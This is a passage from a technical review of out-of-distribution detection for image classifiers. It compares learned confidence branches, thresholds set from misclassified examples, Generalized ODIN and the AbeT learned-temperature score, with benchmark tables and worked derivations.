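| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 93.9% | 97.1% | 41.6% | 19.2% |
| SVHN, DenseNet | 97.3% | 98.9% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 96.7% | 98.7% | 15.7% | 5.3% |
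| SVHN, VGG13 | 97.3% | 99.2% | 14.2% | 4.3% |

The learned confidence did better in every row, and its training used no OOD images or labels for errors. So on these datasets, a score learned from the network's difficulties with familiar images also helped detect unfamiliar ones.

Random noise gave less consistent results. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the WideResNet's learned confidence accepted 30.4% of images made of Gaussian noise, against 68.6% for softmax. With VGG13, learned confidence accepted 84.1% and softmax 31.1%. Yet the VGG13 network trained on house numbers accepted only 0.3% of this noise. Noise lies far from any training image, where errors have little effect on the score, so it isn't surprising that the results depended so much on the network and its training data.

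DeVries and Taylor also compared the branch with ODIN, the detector proposed in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN divides the logits by a fixed temperature and slightly alters each image to raise its softmax confidence, which tends to rise more for ID images than for OOD ones. DeVries and Taylor adapted the alteration to raise c instead. Their detector then beat ODIN in five of six comparisons on the pooled images, losing only with DenseNet on CIFAR-10, where it accepted 16.2% of OOD images against ODIN's 7.8%. But they chose the size of the alteration using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, so this comparison doesn't show how well either detector would work without OOD images for tuning.

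### Setting the threshold with errors

A detector that uses a good score can still perform poorly if its threshold is wrong. VGG13 on Gaussian noise is an extreme case. With the threshold set to reject 5% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector accepted 84.1% of the noise. At the best threshold, the percentage of CIFAR-10 images rejected and the percentage of noise accepted add up to only 19, so rejecting somewhat more CIFAR-10 images would have stopped most of the noise.

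To compare thresholds, DeVries and Taylor used the detection error. At a threshold δ it is

E(δ) = ½·P_in(c ≤ δ) + ½·P_out(c > δ)

where P_in(c ≤ δ) is the share of ID inputs rejected, and P_out(c > δ) is the share of OOD inputs accepted. Take the earlier example, with animal photographs scoring 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 and lorries scoring 0.92, 0.55 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.58 rejects no animals and accepts one lorry in three, for a detection error of 16.7%. A threshold of 0.93 rejects two animals in four and no longer accepts any lorries, for 25%. A detector that rejects everything scores 50%.

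The best threshold is the one with the lowest detection error. (The ODIN paper uses "detection error" to mean E(δ) at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so its figures are not comparable.) DeVries and Taylor set a threshold from errors by minimising the detection error with misclassified CIFAR-10 images in place of the OOD inputs and correctly classified ones as the ID inputs. The table shows the detection error of each threshold on CIFAR-10 images and the pooled OOD images.

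| Network | Learned confidence, threshold from OOD images | Learned confidence, threshold from errors | Softmax, threshold from OOD images | Softmax, threshold from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 10.9% | 12.7% | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| WideResNet | 9.7% | 10.6% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| VGG13 | 9.1% | 10.8% | 11.7% | 12.3% |

The errors produced a usable threshold every time. Compared with a threshold set on real OOD images, they raised the detection error by at most 0.6 percentage points for the softmax score and by 0.9 to 1.8 points for the learned confidence. On DenseNet, this reversed the ranking, with the learned confidence better when real OOD images set the threshold (10.9% against 11.6%) but softmax better when errors did (11.8% against 12.7%). A builder who has only errors to work with could therefore choose the wrong detector by relying on a comparison that gives each one its ideal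 threshold.

### Why the threshold was conservative, and what that costs

The threshold set from errors was higher than the best one for OOD images in every test, probably because misclassified images usually have higher confidence than OOD images. Suppose the scores of correctly classified images cluster around 0.9, those of errors around 0.6 and those of OOD images around 0.4, with the same bell-shaped spread in each group. The best threshold between two such groups is halfway between their centres, so it is 0.75 when errors stand in for OOD images and 0.65 when the OOD images themselves are used. If OOD inputs scored higher than errors, which the method does not prevent, the threshold from errors would be lower than the best one. The pooled images in the threshold test did not include noise, the only kind of input on which the learned confidence had done badly.

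The table also gives a minimum for the increase in the share of ID images rejected. Raising the threshold can only increase that share and reduce the share of OOD images accepted. With DenseNet's learned confidence, the detection error still rose by 1.8 points, so the share of ID images rejected must have risen by at least 3.6 points, or 360 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The minimum increase is 1.8 points for WideResNet and 3.4 for VGG13. For the softmax score, it is between 0.2 and 1.2 points.

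Some of those extra rejections may be useful because they catch images that DenseNet misclassified. It misclassified 4.4% of the test images, and detection error counts rejecting one of them as a mistake. DeVries and Taylor point out that this threshold is also the best one for catching misclassifications, so a user who wants to catch both these and unfamiliar inputs might prefer it. The published figures don't separate the rejected images into correctly classified and misclassified ones.

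Detection error also weights familiar and OOD inputs equally, as if half of all inputs were OOD. If only one input in a hundred is OOD and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the extra 3.6 points for DenseNet would mean rejecting at least 356 more familiar inputs in every 10,000 inputs, of which only 100 would be OOD. A builder could give misclassified examples less weight when choosing the threshold, but can't tell from them how common OOD inputs will be.

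### How far the 2018 test reaches

The threshold test covered one training set of small images and one pool of OOD images. It also relied on few errors, since each of the three networks misclassifies only about 350 to 540 of the CIFAR-10 test images. The plots of detection error against threshold use that test set for both the errors and the familiar images. If the figures in the table do too, the threshold was scored on images that were also used to choose it, an advantage it would not have in practice.

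Most of the OOD images were easy to tell from the training classes. Scenes made up 59% of the pool, while CIFAR-10 consists of animals and vehicles. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for OOD detection, classes scenes as "far" OOD data and TinyImageNet as "near". It excludes the shrunken versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, which supplied 20,000 of the 48,925 images in the 2018 pool, because obvious artefacts make them trivial to detect. It also removes 1,203 TinyImageNet images that overlap with CIFAR, a step that DeVries and Taylor do not mention taking.

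Zhang and colleagues retested the confidence branch on cleaner and larger datasets, and its advantage over softmax mostly disappeared.

| Training data | Near OOD, softmax | Near OOD, learned confidence | Far OOD, softmax | Far OOD, learned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 71.6% | 77.8% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 79.1% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
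| ImageNet-1K | 76.0% | 70.7% | 85.2% | 83.9% |

The figures are AUROCs, from ResNet-18 networks in the first three rows and a larger ResNet-50 in the last. On CIFAR-10 the branch still scores higher than softmax, and the difference can matter at a particular threshold. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) lists an FPR@95 of 31.3% for the branch on the near-OOD images, against 48.2% for softmax. On CIFAR-100 the branch scores about nine points lower than softmax on both near and far OOD images. A shortage of held-out errors does not explain this, because the CIFAR-100 network got 23% of its test images wrong, compared with 5% for CIFAR-10. The two networks may have differed in how many training errors were left for the branch to learn from, but the benchmark doesn't report those numbers.

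*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still describes the branch as a score for both kinds of failure, but the branch's 2018 results on CIFAR-10 are not a good guide to how it performs with more classes.

### Thresholds without OOD data since 2025

Few papers test thresholds, partly because most report the AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended this metric because it "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection".

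Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, used errors to set a threshold in an industrial setting. Their classifier judges weld quality from current and voltage measurements. They trained it on overlap joints, where one sheet of metal lies on top of another, and treated T-joints as OOD. They divided the held-out overlap welds into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, then chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Detection error equals (1 − J)/2, so maximising J minimises detection error, which is the procedure DeVries and Taylor used.

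In a simulated production run of 53 successive batches, the detector flagged 17 for retraining. The factory would have needed new quality labels for 68% fewer batches than if it had retrained on every one. Classification got worse when the new welds first appeared, around batches 10 to 15, but after batch 20 it was about as good as with constant retraining. This suggests that a threshold set from errors can be useful in practice, although Hahn and colleagues did not try a different threshold for comparison.

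Their direct measure of OOD detection is less encouraging. It compares the classifier's performance on ID data, A, with its performance on OOD data, B:

score = (1.5·A − B) / (1.5·A)

The best detector scored 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.08 over five runs. The score would be 0.33 if the classifier did equally well on both kinds of data, so the result is weak evidence that the detector recognised T-joints. The classifier was also right on only about 65% of welds in a two-class task, so many of the errors used to set the threshold were probably unrelated to unfamiliarity.

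Many detectors have settings that affect the score itself, such as the level at which to clip large activations, and researchers normally tune these on a set of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The ODIN paper reported that the choice of tuning images appeared to be unimportant. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that with newer detectors this choice could change which detector came out best, much as the change of proxy had done for DenseNet in 2018.

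They left some classes out of training, used those as OOD data for tuning, and compared this method with tuning on Gaussian noise and on adversarially altered ID images. They did not try errors as a substitute. The choice of tuning data mattered most for detectors with many settings. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on handwritten digits, a detector with seven settings had an AUROC of 51.8% after tuning on noise and 78.7% after tuning on left-out classes. A detector with one setting had 83.0% after tuning on noise and 82.6% after tuning on left-out classes. Tuning on left-out classes was often, but not always, about as good as tuning on real OOD images. On CIFAR-10, the detector with seven settings reached 86.8% on near-OOD images after tuning on left-out classes, compared with 89.7% after tuning on real OOD images.

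Leaving classes out requires training additional networks, 50 of them for CIFAR-10, whereas using held-out errors requires only a labelled validation set. But Mondal and colleagues tuned for AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, so their results do not show whether left-out classes would also give a better threshold than errors do.

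## Learning a temperature from errors: the AbeT experiments

The ordinary cross-entropy loss trains the learned temperature T(x) together with the rest of the network. Unlike the 2018 confidence branch, T(x) therefore needs no extra loss term, no budget to keep such a term useful, and no rule for withholding hints.

### Generalized ODIN

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, wanted to free ODIN from its need for OOD images to tune on. They start by writing out the unstated condition behind a classifier's probabilities, that the input is ID:

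p(y | ID, x) = p(y, ID | x) / p(ID | x)

Suppose the animal classifier receives a photograph of a lorry. The probability that the picture is ID and shows a cat might be 9%, and the probability that it is ID at all might be 10%. The classifier outputs only the ratio of the two, so it labels the lorry "cat" with 90% confidence. Either probability alone would have been low enough to flag the lorry as unfamiliar.

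Hsu and colleagues therefore built the logits as a ratio too. If z_c(x) is the score of class c before division, its logit is z_c(x) / T(x). The temperature comes from one additional linear layer that reads the features, followed by batch normalisation, which rescales the layer's outputs, and a sigmoid function, which brings them to between 0 and 1. One of the formulas they tried for z_c is the cosine similarity

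z_c(x) = w_c · φ(x) / (‖w_c‖ ‖φ(x)‖)

where w_c is the weight vector of class c. This score depends only on the angle between the features and the class's weights, and it lies between −1 and 1.

Cosine logits are so small that a network has to learn low temperatures to fit its training data. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its own class and 0 with each of nine others. Softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 21% at T = 1, but practically 100% at T = 0.05.

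Hsu and colleagues used either the largest z_c or T(x) itself as the detection score, with higher values indicating an ID input. They expected T(x), like p(ID | x), to be low on unfamiliar inputs, because z_c tends to be small where training data are sparse and the network can compensate by dividing by a smaller number. They acknowledge that without OOD data the structure encourages this behaviour but cannot guarantee it.

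On CIFAR-100, their DenseNet reached AUROCs of 95% to 99% on six sets of real OOD images, against 76% to 79% for softmax. These figures use the largest cosine similarity and an ODIN-style alteration of the images, which they tuned on ID images alone. In a harder test, they trained a network on photographs of 173 classes from a larger dataset, DomainNet, and tested it on photographs of the other 172 classes. The AUROC was 69.8%, below softmax's 75.1%. When the OOD images were sketches of the training classes, the AUROC was 84.5%, against 75.5% for softmax. The method detected a change of style better than it detected new classes, which are harder to detect and are what novelty more commonly means.

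### How errors move the temperature

LeVine and colleagues took over the learned temperature and the cosine logits, and attributed their usefulness to errors. The derivative of the loss shows how errors enter. Let p_c be the probability of class c after the division, and y the correct class. The loss for one example is

L = −z_y/T + log Σ_c exp(z_c/T)

and its derivative with respect to the temperature is

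∂L/∂T = (z_y − Σ_c p_c z_c) / T²

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the class scores. Training lowers T when the correct class scores above this average and raises T when it scores below. A correctly classified example pushes T down because its correct class has the highest score. A confidently misclassified example pushes T up. A narrowly misclassified example can push T either way, as the last row of this table illustrates. There are ten classes, and every class not listed has a score of 0.

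| Example | Score of predicted class | Score of correct class | Temperature with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.90 | as low as possible |
| Confidently wrong | 0.90 | 0 | as high as possible |
| Narrowly wrong | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Training on the narrowly wrong example lowers T whenever T is above 0.13. At those temperatures, the eight clearly wrong classes still have enough probability that lowering T raises the probability of the correct class.

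As with the confidence branch, inputs with the same features must share one value. Take a group of such inputs for which the predicted class has score m and the other nine have 0, and suppose that the network is wrong on a fraction r of them. The average loss is lowest when the predicted class has a probability of exactly 1 − r, so the best temperature is

T = m / log(9(1 − r)/r)

With m = 0.9, an error rate of 2% gives T = 0.15 and an error rate of 30% gives T = 0.30. Errors have a large effect even at the 2% rate, because at that temperature each error influences T 49 times as strongly as a correct example.

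LeVine and colleagues say that training makes T higher on inputs where the classifier is uncertain, including OOD inputs. Hsu and colleagues expected T to be lower on OOD inputs. The formula allows either result, because T rises when the error rate rises and falls when the similarity m falls. Halving m to 0.45 while keeping the error rate at 2% lowers T from 0.15 to 0.07. An unfamiliar image may have features like those of misclassified images and also a low similarity to every class, and the formula doesn't determine which effect will be larger.

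### Removing a factor from the energy score

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses all the logits and a fixed temperature:

E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(z_c/T)

It is meant to be strongly negative on ID inputs and close to 0 on OOD inputs. LeVine and colleagues replaced the fixed temperature with T(x) and then deleted the T in front. They call the result Ablated Learned Temperature Energy, or AbeT:

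AbeT(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c(x)/T(x))

The deletion matters because the two appearances of T have opposing effects. Suppose two images have the same class scores, 0.9 for one class and 0 for the other nine, but the network's uncertainty is high for the first image and low for the second.

| Image | T(x) | AbeT score | Score with the factor T(x) in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 1 | −2.44 | −2.44 |
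| Sure | 0.05 | −18.0 | −0.90 |

AbeT correctly treats the second image as more familiar, but multiplying by T(x) reverses the order. With K classes, the size of the multiplied score lies between the largest z_c and that value plus T·log K, so the multiplication cancels most of the effect of the division. What remains of that effect makes an input look more familiar as its temperature rises.

LeVine and colleagues measured the effect in trained networks. On CIFAR-100, FPR@95 was 31.19% without the factor and 76.08% with it. The table also includes their results for T(x) alone. They label these "GODIN", after Generalized ODIN, although Hsu and colleagues had preferred the largest cosine similarity. All figures are FPR@95, averaged over four OOD datasets.

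| Training data | T(x) alone | Energy with T(x), factor kept | AbeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.9% | 17.6% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.1% | 76.1% | 31.2% |
| ImageNet-1k | 52.8% | 57.8% | 43.4% |

(The main comparison gives AbeT 40.0% on ImageNet-1k instead of 43.4%, without an explanation for the difference.)

Deleting the factor, which amounts to dividing the score by T(x), improved detection. If OOD images usually had lower temperatures than ID images, the division would have made them look more familiar and detection would have suffered. OOD images in these networks therefore probably had higher temperatures, as LeVine and colleagues claim, though this evidence is indirect. Their appendix nevertheless lists T(x) among the scores that are higher on ID inputs, which may be a mistake.

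Hsu and colleagues found the opposite in some of their networks. With cosine logits on CIFAR-10, T(x) was usually higher on ID images, with an average AUROC of 88% over six sets of real OOD images. On CIFAR-100, the average was 46%, so T(x) barely distinguished ID from OOD images. The two groups used different architectures and training recipes, and neither paper explains why the temperatures behaved differently.

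### Benchmark results

For the CIFAR experiments, LeVine and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small network with about 276,000 parameters. The temperature layer adds 64 more. For ImageNet-1k, they used a much larger ResNetv2-101. They trained every classifier from scratch, and each one's accuracy stayed within 1% of a standard classifier's. The OOD images for CIFAR were textures, house numbers and two collections of scenes. For ImageNet, they were plants, textures and two collections of scenes, with classes that overlap ImageNet's removed.

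Each entry in the table is the FPR@95 averaged over the four OOD datasets. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer at inference time and adjusts the rest. It can be combined with either the energy score or AbeT.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60.5% | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| Energy | 39.7% | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Energy with ASH | 20.0% | 37.6% | 16.7% |
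| AbeT | 12.5% | 31.1% | 40.0% |
| AbeT with ASH | 10.9% | 30.6% | 3.7% |

AbeT did very well on the two CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-1k, it beat the plain energy score but accepted more than twice as many OOD images as energy with ASH. Adding ASH to AbeT lowered the share of OOD images it accepted to 3.7%, the best result in the comparison. In a separate ImageNet test with a DenseNet-121, AbeT had an FPR@95 of 33.0% and the next-best detector had 41.0%, but that test did not include ASH.

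The claimed 43.43% reduction in FPR@95 is the average of the relative reductions on the three training sets, each comparing the best version of AbeT with the best rival. On ImageNet, for example, FPR@95 drops from 16.7% to 3.7%, a reduction of 78%. AbeT by itself does not improve on the best rival there, so the average is a better measure of what AbeT can add to other methods than of how it performs alone.

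On some individual datasets, the ranking of methods is the reverse of their ranking on the four-dataset average. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the plain energy score accepted 3.9% of OOD images from the cropped-scenes dataset, while AbeT accepted 10.6%. AbeT's advantage came from the other three datasets, where energy accepted 46% to 59% and AbeT 12% to 15%. The published spreads are standard deviations across OOD datasets, so they do not measure how much the results would change if the network were retrained. LeVine and colleagues also took several of the figures for competing methods from earlier papers, some of which used other architectures.

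None of the CIFAR test sets consists of new classes of animals or vehicles. This is a serious gap because a related score did worse than softmax on DomainNet when the new classes were photographed in the same style as the familiar ones.

LeVine and colleagues also tested AbeT on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They trained the network on street scenes and measured how well AbeT detected unfamiliar objects. On LostAndFound, which shows items such as boxes and tyres on roads, AbeT's FPR@95 was 3.4%, against 15.6% for the best competing method that did not train on outliers. On RoadAnomaly, whose obstacles include zebras and cows, the figures were 53.5% and 56.3%. PEBAL, which does train on outliers, did better on both datasets, with 0.8% and 44.6%.

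For object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects, the gain was small. AbeT raised the AUROC from 60.7% to 65.3%, but its FPR@95 was 88.8%, so it accepted most boxes around unfamiliar objects.

### Separating errors from the other ingredients

AbeT changes several things at once, so its good benchmark results don't show that misclassified training examples produced them. It replaces the ordinary logits with cosine similarities, trains the features together with a temperature, and combines the two in a new score. When LeVine and colleagues reversed only the first change, AbeT's average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 12.5% to 30.4%. The choice of logits therefore accounts for a large part of AbeT's success there.

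Hsu and colleagues further separate the effects of the components in their experiments. They trained ResNet-34 networks with and without a learned temperature, and scored unaltered images in several ways. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over the six sets of real OOD images.

| Logits and training data | No learned temperature | Learned temperature, scored by largest z_c | Learned temperature, scored by T(x) alone |
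|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 98% | 97% |
| Cosine, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 97% | 88% |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-100 | 77% | 83% | 63% |
| Cosine, CIFAR-100 | 62% | 92% | 46% |

T(x) alone was no better than chance, yet training a cosine network with it raised the network's AUROC from 62% to 92% (last row). The score used there leaves T(x) out, so the temperature must have helped that network mainly by changing its features. Without a temperature, cosine logits can't produce confident probabilities, so part of the improvement may come from letting the network fit its data properly.

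Hsu and colleagues suspected overfitting. When they trained the CIFAR-100 network with heavy dropout, which switches off a random 70% of the features at each step, the AUROC of T(x) alone rose from 46% to 80%. Dropout probably also left more training errors from which the network could learn the temperature. But a higher T(x) still counted as evidence of an ID image in the score, whereas LeVine and colleagues say the network learns the opposite relationship from errors.

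The formula for the best temperature suggests another reason for doubt. In the simplified group with nine scores of 0, inserting the best T into the AbeT score gives

AbeT = −log(9/r)

The similarity m cancels, so the score depends only on the error rate. It is −6.1 at an error rate of 2% and −3.4 at 30%. A perfectly trained AbeT would therefore rank inputs in the same order as the ideal error detector and accept unfamiliar inputs wherever the classifier rarely fails.

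A real temperature layer is too simple to adjust perfectly, which may help detection. Suppose a lorry gets T = 0.15, the same as the group with the 2% error rate, but its largest similarity is only 0.3. Its AbeT score is −2.8, closer to 0 than the score of the group with the 30% error rate. The detector would flag the lorry because it resembles no class, even though nothing the temperature layer learned from errors applied to it.

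LeVine and colleagues call their explanation "intuition (but not proof)". They support it by showing that OOD images tend to lie near misclassified ones in the network's feature space, and that detection breaks down on handwritten digits once few training errors remain. Their published comparisons do not include a network that has the same cosine logits as AbeT but learns a single temperature for all inputs. Adding one would be useful because that network could still become confident, but its temperature would be the same for the inputs it tends to misclassify as for all others.

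### Other temperatures that vary by input

Later papers obtain a temperature for each input in other ways. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2023) estimates it with a different training strategy, called anchoring. *ATS Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Enhancing Out of Distribution Detection Methods* (Krumpl, 2024) does not change the trained classifier. According to *VOLTA* (2026), the method calculates the temperature from the activations of intermediate layers and uses it to improve existing detectors.

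*AOE* (2026) returns to training with outliers, using a learnable temperature to adjust the uniform target labels of outlier exposure. Its information about unfamiliar inputs comes from the outliers, so any success is not evidence for learning from errors.

OOD detectors tend to be worse than softmax at detecting errors. If AbeT's advantage comes from misclassified training examples, AbeT should have less of this weakness than detectors that use only the similarity between an input and the known classes.

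## Where errors and unfamiliar inputs lie in trained networks

LeVine and colleagues' explanation for AbeT assumes that a trained network places unfamiliar images among the ones it misclassifies. If so, a score that flags errors should also flag unfamiliar images. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by comparing correctly classified, misclassified and unfamiliar images in trained networks.

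### The neighbours of OOD images

LeVine and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with AbeT's cosine logits and learned temperature. For each photograph in a set of out-of-distribution scenes, they found the CIFAR-10 test image with the most similar features. The network had misclassified 23.58% of these neighbours, compared with 8.11% of all test images, so errors were about 2.9 times as common among the neighbours as in the whole test set.

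Even so, more than three quarters of the neighbours were correctly classified. A detector that rejected an image whenever its nearest test image was misclassified would catch about 24% of the scenes. If new CIFAR-10 images have a misclassified neighbour about 8% of the time, its AUROC would be roughly 58%, whereas AbeT reached 98% on scenes from the same dataset. A single neighbour is a crude measure of the error rate around an image, and a detector that averaged over many would probably do better. But the neighbour count alone leaves most of AbeT's success unexplained. The search also returns a neighbour for every scene, however distant, and LeVine and colleagues do not report the distances.

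LeVine and colleagues also compared AbeT scores, which are closer to 0 for inputs that the detector treats as less familiar. The average was −20.88 for misclassified test images and −33.29 for correctly classified ones, with 99% confidence intervals of ±0.57 and ±0.93. The averages clearly differ, but individual scores vary far more than the intervals suggest, because the intervals measure only how precisely the averages are known. If the researchers calculated the intervals in the usual way, the standard deviations were about 6 for misclassified images and 35 for correctly classified ones, so the two groups may overlap a good deal.

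To measure how errors compare with OOD images, which neither average does, LeVine and colleagues tested four detectors on CIFAR-10, using either only the correctly classified images or only the errors as the ID inputs. Thresholds that accepted 95% of the correctly classified images also accepted between 11% and 37% of OOD images, while thresholds that accepted 95% of the errors accepted between 39% and 85%. Errors were harder to separate from OOD images in every case, but even the worst detector could tell the two apart to some extent, since random scores would have accepted 95% of the OOD images.

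### Eight epochs of handwritten digits

LeVine and colleagues argue that AbeT stops working when the network makes too few training errors. Their evidence comes from a network trained to classify MNIST's handwritten digits, with photographs of textures as the OOD images. They measured its training accuracy and AUROC after several epochs, or passes through the training set. The last column converts the accuracy into the number of errors on MNIST's 60,000 training images.

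| Epoch | Training accuracy | AUROC | Training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.56% | 37.32% | about 30,900 |
| 3 | 88.25% | 95.50% | about 7,050 |
| 6 | 95.95% | 79.63% | about 2,430 |
| 7 | 97.28% | 38.73% | about 1,630 |
| 8 | 98.20% | 7.89% | about 1,080 |

An AUROC below 50% means the ranking is mostly reversed. After the eighth epoch, a random texture scored as more familiar than a random digit in 92% of pairs.

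From the third epoch onwards, the AUROC falls as the errors disappear, which fits the argument. The first epoch does not fit. The network got more than half of its training images wrong, but its AUROC was about the same as after the seventh epoch, when it got fewer than 3% wrong. LeVine and colleagues could reply that errors are uninformative when they occur everywhere, because they no longer show which kinds of image are difficult. That is plausible, but it means that the location of the errors matters as well as their number, and the table gives only the number.

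A shortage of errors also doesn't easily explain the size of the reversal. If the temperature layer had nothing left to learn from, we might expect an uninformative score, with an AUROC near 50%. But after the eighth epoch, the score separated digits from textures very well, in the wrong direction. Another possible explanation is that the textures ended up where the network almost never failed, like most of the OOD inputs in the example with two normal distributions.

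The number of training errors fell by about 1,350 between the sixth and eighth epochs, but training also changed the network's features, class weights and temperature layer. Any of these changes could have caused the AUROC to fall. The experiment used only one OOD dataset, and LeVine and colleagues report no repeated runs.

### Similar scores, different features

In *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-classified Samples*, Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023) measured how well existing detectors separate all three groups. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and video classifiers on UCF101, a set of human action clips, and used other image and video datasets as OOD inputs. The table shows AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as the OOD data.

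| Detector | Correct vs OOD | Correct vs errors | Errors vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.7% | 85.7% | 50.6% |
| Learned confidence | 84.6% | 82.6% | 55.1% |
| ODIN | 88.4% | 80.8% | 64.4% |

Softmax confidence separated correctly classified images from both misclassified and OOD images, but it could not separate misclassified images from OOD images. Results for video were similar. Across all the image and video detectors that Cen and colleagues list in detail, the AUROC for misclassified against OOD inputs ranged from 48.9% to 64.5%.

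These figures also show how much errors lower a detector's result in an ordinary OOD test. If e is the classifier's error rate, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC(all ID vs OOD) = (1 − e) · AUROC(correct vs OOD) + e · AUROC(errors vs OOD)

The ResNet-50 misclassified 26.7% of its test images. For softmax, the formula gives 0.733 × 84.7% + 0.267 × 50.6% = 75.6%, which matches the published result. The errors therefore lower the detector's score by nine points.

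The same formula explains part of the common finding that more accurate classifiers are better at OOD detection. Cen and colleagues raised the network's accuracy from 59.4% to 73.3% by changing the data augmentation and training for longer, and the AUROC of its softmax score rose from 68.6% to 75.6%. If the correctly classified and misclassified images had each stayed as well separated from the OOD images as before, the smaller share of errors would still have raised the AUROC by about 4.4 of those 7.0 points, so most of the improvement did not require OOD images to become easier to recognise.

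Cen and colleagues found that the features of misclassified images were more like those of correctly classified images than those of OOD images. They conclude that misclassified and OOD images get similar scores because of how detectors calculate scores from the features.

This can be true even though the neighbour experiment found errors to be unusually common near OOD images. Suppose the features were positions on a line, with correct images at 0, errors at 1 and OOD images at 3. The errors would be closer to the correct images than to the OOD images, but they would still be the nearest group to the OOD images. Cen and colleagues describe a similar order, with correct images nearest the training data, errors further away and OOD images furthest. A detector trained to separate 0 from 1 would also reject 3 if its score kept rising with distance. Real features have many dimensions, so the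 direction from correct images to errors may differ from the direction to OOD images.

Later studies support the view that the choice of score matters. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, most of them trained on data with some wrong labels. Softmax had a median AUROC of about 50% for separating misclassified images from OOD images, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. Only four detectors had a median of at least 60%, and all four use the network's features.

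*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found much larger differences between detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The table compares softmax with two detectors that use features. KNN measures the distance from an input's features to those of nearby training images. GRAM checks whether the correlations between features at several depths in the network fall within the range seen during training.

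| Detector | Correct vs OOD | Errors vs OOD | Correct vs errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

GRAM was no better than chance at telling errors from correct images, but it separated both groups from OOD images equally well. These networks therefore contain much information about unfamiliarity that is unrelated to whether the classifier is right. This is a problem for detectors trained on errors, which would not learn GRAM's score from right-or-wrong labels because that score alone does not help predict those labels.

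GRAM is not reliable on every network. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues got the best GRAM results with a convolutional network, but the method often scored below 50% on two other architectures.

Familiar images that are classified correctly can also receive low scores. In *TrustLoRA*, Zhu and Zhang (2025) corrupted CIFAR-10 test images and found that the classifier's confidence then separated known from unknown classes poorly. They also found that confidence on correctly classified corrupted images overlapped with confidence on misclassified ones. The detector may therefore give a low score to an image of a cat in fog even when the classifier labels it correctly.

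Evidence from training with real outliers also suggests that networks treat errors and OOD inputs differently. If a network handled both the same way, training it to have low confidence on outliers should also lower its confidence on errors. Cen and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved the separation of correctly classified inputs from OOD inputs, but left their separation from errors about the same or worse. *OpenMix* (2023) likewise reports no gain in detecting errors.

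### What training errors consist of

How closely an error resembles an unfamiliar input may depend on what caused it. The mathematical analysis distinguished two causes, overlapping classes and sparse data. Faulty labels add two more, because training counts any answer that disagrees with the label as wrong. The table shows all four using the animal classifier.

| Cause | Example | What it can teach a detector about unfamiliar inputs |
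|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A photograph too blurred to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog | Little, since it lies between two familiar classes |
| Rarity | One of the few cats photographed from below | Something, since unfamiliar objects may also have unusual features |
| Wrong label | A sharp photograph of a cat that someone labelled "dog" | Nothing, since the image is ordinary |
| Foreign example | A fox that someone labelled "dog" | A lot, since it is an actual OOD input |

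The causes can occur together. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that human annotators are more likely to mislabel ambiguous or rare images, so real labelling mistakes tend to occur on difficult images.

Foreign examples are rare in a carefully checked dataset such as CIFAR-10, but they can be common in data collected from the web. *Learning with Out-of-Distribution Data for Audio Classification* (Iqbal, Cao and colleagues, 2020) uses FSDnoisy18k, a collection of 18,532 sound clips in 20 classes. People had checked the labels of only 10% of the training clips. An earlier estimate was that 45% of the other labels were wrong, and 84% of the wrongly labelled clips belonged to none of the 20 classes, so about 38% of the unchecked clips were OOD. Some of the confusion came from similar sounds, such as clarinets and flutes, and some from ambiguous words, such as "keyboard", which can mean an instrument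 or part of a computer.

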